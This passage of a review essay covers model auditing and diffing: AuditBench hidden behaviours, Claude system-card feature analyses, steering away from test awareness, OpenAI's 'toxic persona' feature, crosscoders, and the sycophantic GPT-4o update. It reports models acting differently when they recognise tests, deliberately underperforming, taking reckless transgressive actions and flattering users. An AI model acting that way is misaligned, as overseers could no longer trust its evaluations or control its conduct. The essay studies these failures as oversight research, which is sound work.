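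After reading 15 such answers, GPT-5 identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts on document-trained models. On conversation-trained models it succeeded in only 18–38% of attempts, which is about as often as with ordinary tools, or less often. Truncation may mostly undo the models' secrecy training, which would explain the difference, because conversation-trained models seldom confessed even before that training.

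AuditBench may suit this method unusually well, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the secrecy as separate adapters, then added them together. If the behaviour adapter made the larger change, the first term would come mostly from it. Anyone with both adapters could check this by comparing each with the first term. The behaviour and the secrecy might be much harder to separate in a model that learned both in the same training run.

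The blog post also reports a test of the method on an adapter trained for the 52 reward-model biases. GPT-5 identified none of them with one term and three of them with either two or three terms. It mentioned reward models only when given three terms. GPT-5 could name at most ten biases because it was limited to ten guesses, but the results are still far weaker than on models with a single behaviour.

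The high success rates aren't directly comparable with AuditBench's own because the investigators differ (GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and the blog post appears to use AuditBench models from before a correction. Sheshadri and colleagues found that 11.2% of the KTO training pairs wrongly taught models to write user messages, so they retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

### Black-box comparisons that do as well

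Naphade and colleagues also tested adversarial decoding, which uses only the two models' next-token scores (logits) and exaggerates the differences between them as the tuned model writes. Suppose the tuned model's logit for "Russia" is 3 higher than the original's, although both models rarely write the word. Adding twice the difference raises the logit by another 6, which makes the word about 400 times as likely relative to tokens on which the models agree. According to the paper, this method performed as well as SVD truncation. It also worked when a model with a safety prompt replaced the original model as the reference.

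*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a similar result for SAEs. A language model that compared two models' outputs did about as well as an SAE-based method and typically found more abstract differences. Comparing two models can evidently work well without using their activations or weights.

Access to the weights can also help without any analysis of what they represent. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. This brought out the behaviour more strongly in models that already had it than in controls. The difference disappeared when they trained too large a share of the parameters, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour with enough training.

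Results also vary with the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes clinical models with planted racial, gender or age biases. An auditing agent found racial biases most often and age biases least often. Its black-box success correlated at 0.79 with how often a model verbalised its bias. If planted behaviours are unusually easy to elicit in words, benchmarks built from them will favour methods that question the model.

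### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Before these comparisons, Hendrycks and Hiscott had argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that the field should receive fewer resources. They see large models as complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They think researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model neuron by neuron, just as meteorologists don't predict the weather by following individual molecules.

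Their argument depends on how much an explanation has to leave out. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, but a person can only work with an explanation perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same. A short explanation must therefore omit most of the unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous.

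They also cite disappointing results from earlier interpretability work. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that affect a classifier's output, barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did a single task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent, and DeepMind gave them lower priority.

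The argument from length is strong against complete explanations, but an audit doesn't need a complete explanation. "The model does whatever it thinks reward models like" is short and explains many odd answers without describing how the model does arithmetic. The argument from unusual cases is harder to answer. Finding one hidden objective doesn't rule out another, and neither an SAE nor a long series of prompts can rule one out.

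Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. Researchers can use it to find a concept such as honesty in the activations and then strengthen or suppress it. This overlaps with the probes and steering vectors that many interpretability researchers use, so the disagreement is partly about which methods count as mechanistic. AuditBench doesn't show that such methods are generally better for auditing. Steering towards honesty had the lowest success rate reported above, while another kind of steering was among the best white-box tools.

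### Interpretability researchers who want simpler methods

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. Nanda doesn't see a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Nanda's team changed its approach in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task that gives measurable feedback and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning. It recommends developing more complex methods only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

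This position is easier to defend than a general rejection of interpretability. It would have required the hidden-objective audit to include a comparison with text search, and it still allows the use of an SAE where one adds something. The AuditBench results support it, since simple black-box methods found more hidden behaviours than any white-box tool.

### Replies to the critics

Critics of the pragmatic approach think it uses the wrong measure of success. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if researchers must beat black-box baselines on every task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. A comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. These are reasonable arguments for funding basic research, but they don't give an auditor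 who has to assess a model next month any reason to choose an SAE over well-designed prompts.

A model can behave well for bad reasons. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* that RLHF and adversarial testing address a model's outputs and may overlook deceptive reasoning behind them. They want developers to design models to be interpretable from the start, but concede that current interpretability methods are expensive, don't yet scale to the largest models and can produce convincing explanations with no causal support. The fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built show that a model's outputs don't always reveal how it will behave after further training.

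*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) argues for examining a model's internals because a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so the secret should be present in the activations even when the model won't state it. But an auditor who doesn't know what the secret is may fail to recognise it among thousands of features, as the agent failed to recognise the hardcoded tests. Training can also weaken the internal signals that probes rely on.

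AuditBench provides little evidence about models that behave well for bad reasons, because each of its models shows its hidden behaviour in suitable conversations, so a lucky prompt can reveal it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A model that underperforms consistently may look just like one that lacks the ability, which leaves an auditor no odd answer to investigate. A benchmark of such models, with honest but less capable ones as controls, would test whether interpretability can detect what a model's behaviour doesn't reveal.

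## What post-training changed inside large released models

Researchers planted behaviours in the AuditBench models. A developer about to release a commercial model has to look for unplanned changes, and post-training may have made many at once. Anthropic has published comparisons of the internals of its Claude models since 2025, and OpenAI has published one of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on deliberately bad data. OpenAI also withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users. Its account of that failure cites training decisions and test results but no evidence from inside the model.

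### Features that rose during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety and capabilities report published with the model, was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training and checked that it also worked on other snapshots. They then ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same texts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.

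Four of the text sets were scenarios that tempt the model into misconduct, such as blackmail or falsifying records. On each, features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. The feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two sets, third on another and fifth on the last. Other features in this group respond to machine-generated text, fiction and discussions of AI safety. On one set, the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the rise there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

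These rankings are weak evidence by themselves. The same lists include features for colons in data files, C# code and Japanese characters, and the feature that rose most on the financial crimes scenarios was for sexual roleplay. The researchers had to pick out the features that seemed meaningful.

But a careful comparison of outputs would also have revealed the trend. As training progressed, the model's outputs more often included statements that it was being tested. Anthropic also amplified the differences between the model's logits and those of Claude Sonnet 4, much as in adversarial decoding. The resulting outputs described the scenarios as tests more often, and often sooner.

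The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because Claude's post-training combines RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback and other methods, and Anthropic also introduced a new safety training pipeline for Sonnet 4.5. The synthetic honeypots closely resemble scenarios Anthropic used in training. Training on artificial scenarios may have made the model better at recognising them, though only retraining without them could confirm this. Anthropic suspects that the ability existed near the start of post-training and only became more prominent, partly because the UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't especially good at recognising tests when asked to.

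The features hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. Minder and colleagues likewise found that broad chat tuning leaves few traces on unrelated text.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed these features

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may behave worse in real use. Testers can discard answers in which the model mentions a test, but they can't tell from the remaining answers whether it recognised one silently. To measure how much this recognition affects behaviour, Anthropic steered the model away from 14 directions related to it.

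Ten were SAE features, including the four that had risen. The remaining four came from pairs of sentences. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations on a sentence announcing a real scenario from those on a sentence announcing a fictional one.

| Scenarios | Model mentions a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
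| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test, but it deleted them when one direction was suppressed. Steering along ten random SAE features of equal length produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect isn't due to disruption alone. This control is a better match for the SAE features than for the sentence-pair vectors, which had different lengths.

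Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage prompts. The most effective suppression therefore removed roughly three quarters of Sonnet 4.5's advantage on the honeypots, but only a small part on research sabotage. On financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned a test and never misbehaved, with or without suppression. Anthropic concludes that test awareness explains some but not all of the improvement. This seems right, though the share evidently varies a lot by scenario.

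It is less certain that the directions represent only awareness of tests. The feature for fake or suspicious content also promotes the word "fraud". A model deciding whether to falsify accounts needs to recognise fraud, so suppressing this feature might impair its ability to recognise wrongdoing as well as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might mix awareness with ethics, but considers this less likely because the sentence pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the texts and tokens linked to the SAE features don't suggest that the features encode ethics directly. The second reason is less convincing for the feature that promotes "fraud", which had some of the strongest effects in longer conversations with an automated auditor. In those conversations, the steered model followed harmful instructions but didn't pursue harmful goals of its own.

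The researchers also checked whether the features predict behaviour without steering. They drew 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot, because the final model mentioned tests too often for this analysis. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features distinguished misaligned from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. The features may still have contributed to the change over training, but they explain little of why the same snapshot behaves well in one response and badly in another.

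The investigation led Anthropic to warn that its tests may understate how often the model would misbehave in real use, and to call for more realistic tests. Anthropic based the release's safeguards on capability tests, not on this investigation. Without the weights, outsiders can count how often the model mentions a test, but they can't repeat the feature comparison or the steering.

### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

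For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic repeated the feature comparison across several post-training checkpoints and found no especially concerning pattern. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on sycophancy tests. Both changes match the aims of the training, which is some evidence that it worked, though the behavioural tests measure this more directly.

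Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 again had a limited effect. Anthropic reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model, while scores for deception and sycophancy stayed near zero. To check whether the model was hiding its knowledge of biology, the researchers suppressed directions for test awareness and refusal while it answered laboratory questions. Its accuracy didn't change significantly, so they found no sign of deliberate underperformance.

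However, the steering may not have removed the awareness. The researchers applied an activation oracle to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any token suggested awareness. Steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, while silent awareness remained fairly common by this measure. If it did remain, the modest effects of steering understate how much awareness matters. But the measure is very sensitive to errors. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness on 2% of tokens, it would flag $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, of transcripts from a model with no awareness.

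The Opus 4.6 card also links a strange behaviour to an incorrect label in the training data. During training, the model sometimes worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but then repeatedly wrote 48, the answer favoured by the mislabelled reward. The researchers used an attribution graph, which maps how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt, to trace this answer to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. This supports the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer. Because the reward came from a labelled solution, the case concerns reinforcement learning on checkable answers, not human preferences.

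With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also began using SAE features to search training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's card, an automated system regularly sampled post-training transcripts and flagged them using features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. The companion page *White-Box Interpretability* says the SAE came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and lists features for security bypasses and guilt over wrongdoing. False alarms do little harm here because the features only have to find transcripts worth reading.

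Testers saw Claude Mythos 5 sometimes take reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the model's card, Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. A transcript alone may not distinguish this from an honest mistake. The difference affects the remedy, because better instructions could correct a misunderstanding but would probably do less for a model that already recognises the rule it is breaking.

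Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 puts its analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The main alignment findings in its summary come from behavioural audits and monitoring of the model's use inside the company. Interpretability has thus become a regular check on Anthropic's behavioural tests, but it hasn't replaced them.

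### A persona feature in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad data

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (June 2025) used a similar comparison to explain a known failure. Other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI reproduced this by fine-tuning on several kinds of bad data, including incorrect advice, and by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers.

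The researchers trained an SAE on the base model's activations, so any feature they found had to represent something that model already encoded. They then looked for features that became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. The most influential was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds strongly to the words of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice had apparently made the model draw more on a kind of character it had learned about in pretraining.

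Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the feature produced misaligned answers, and subtracting the feature from the misaligned models made them behave better. The feature's activation also helped distinguish fine-tuned models that were misaligned from those that weren't.

Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. This is useful in practice, but it needed no knowledge of the feature, and a behavioural test was enough to measure the recovery. The malicious answers alone couldn't explain why training on one narrow subject affected so many others, but the feature offers an explanation.

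In these experiments, the effect came from narrow, deliberately bad data rather than ordinary preference training, so the results don't show that RLHF or DPO strengthens such a persona. Outsiders can't access OpenAI's own models and SAE, but they can study the effect in open models. Kassem and colleagues did this by comparing six open models with their original versions.

### Comparing models with different architectures

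An SAE trained on one model doesn't transfer directly to another with a different architecture, because their activations differ in dimension and meaning. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary before training into features for model A only ($I_A$), for model B only ($I_B$) and for both ($I_S$). It reconstructs each model's activations from the features that model is allowed to use:

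$$\hat h^A = \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B.$$

Features in $I_A$ are never used to reconstruct model B's activations, so crosscoders' usual bias towards shared features doesn't affect them. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers matched stretches of text between them before training on 100 million pairs of activations.

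On artificial data with known concepts, the new design usually found more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it also produced more false positives. These are expected because the new design has to fill its exclusive sections with something. On the real models, most of the supposedly exclusive features didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers selected those with potentially concerning descriptions and tested them by steering.

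| Model | Feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Pro-government statements | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds | Attempts song lyrics but mostly invents them |

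The evidence for the Chinese and copyright features is stronger than for the American one, because subtracting them removed a behaviour the models normally show. The American feature can produce nationalistic text in Llama, but nothing indicates that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, the researchers trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. All the political features got the highest exclusivity score. But a poor translation would also make the effects differ, so the score can't establish that the other model lacks the concept. The researchers claim only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart.

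The results were fairly stable across five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen, which covered three sizes of exclusive section and extra random seeds for the largest. The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American feature in four, while more specific features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three.

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), which announced the work, presents the Chinese Communist Party feature as an "unknown unknown" that ordinary testing can miss. According to the paper itself, however, the researchers expected to find political features because of earlier studies. Copyright refusal is a better example because they hadn't known about it in advance. But anyone who asked both models for song lyrics would have noticed the difference, so the method's contribution was giving researchers the idea to ask.

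The comparison can't show whether preference training produced any of these features, because the models differ in their pretraining data, architecture and every stage of post-training. The researchers make no claim about where the features came from. But the four models and the training code are public, so outsiders can repeat this study more easily than the other studies of released models.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

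OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company post-trains its models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

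In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and feedback a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.86 to 0.78. If the weight of feedback rises to 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total, 1.05 to 0.95. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main signal.

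OpenAI describes this explanation as an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. The thumbs ratings differ from the comparisons in standard RLHF because each user judges a single answer, as in KTO's data.

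Before the release, automated evaluations looked fine, and users in a small trial liked the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely get good ratings, so the trial wasn't an independent check. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

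### Whether model diffing could have caught the problem

Anthropic suggests that a tool like the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder might have flagged the sycophancy before release. Neither the announcement nor the paper tests this, and there are reasons to doubt that this tool would have been the right one.

The tool was designed for unrelated models, but the two versions of GPT-4o were successive updates of one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that, in preliminary experiments, the method could struggle when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. Sycophancy was also probably not new to GPT-4o. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and the old version presumably represented flattery too. If the update only made that concept more active, it would belong among the shared features, and a search for exclusive features wouldn't find it. The paper's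 results make this more likely. The researchers took a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama, translated it into Qwen's activations using only shared features, and got very similar flattery from both models.

Comparing average feature activations, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, seems better suited to detecting a change like GPT-4o's increased flattery. In both models, this method found relevant changes on tests of sycophancy. But OpenAI had no such test in its release process, and with one, the model's answers alone would probably have revealed the problem. On random chat prompts, nearly all of the ten features that rose most in Sonnet 4.5 concerned conversation format. Formatting might have changed less between two finished versions of GPT-4o, making a change related to flattery easier to see.

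OpenAI could test the suggestion by comparing the two versions on ordinary conversations and giving the list of changed features to analysts who don't know what went wrong. The analysts should also receive lists from harmless updates, to show how often they raise false alarms. Outsiders could run a smaller test by training an open model with and without a reward for user approval.

Even if such a comparison had produced a warning, OpenAI might not have changed its decision. Its expert testers had already warned it, and it gave more weight to the favourable ratings. An unexplained rise in a few features might have persuaded the company even less, unless researchers had used those features to find conversations in which the new model flattered people.
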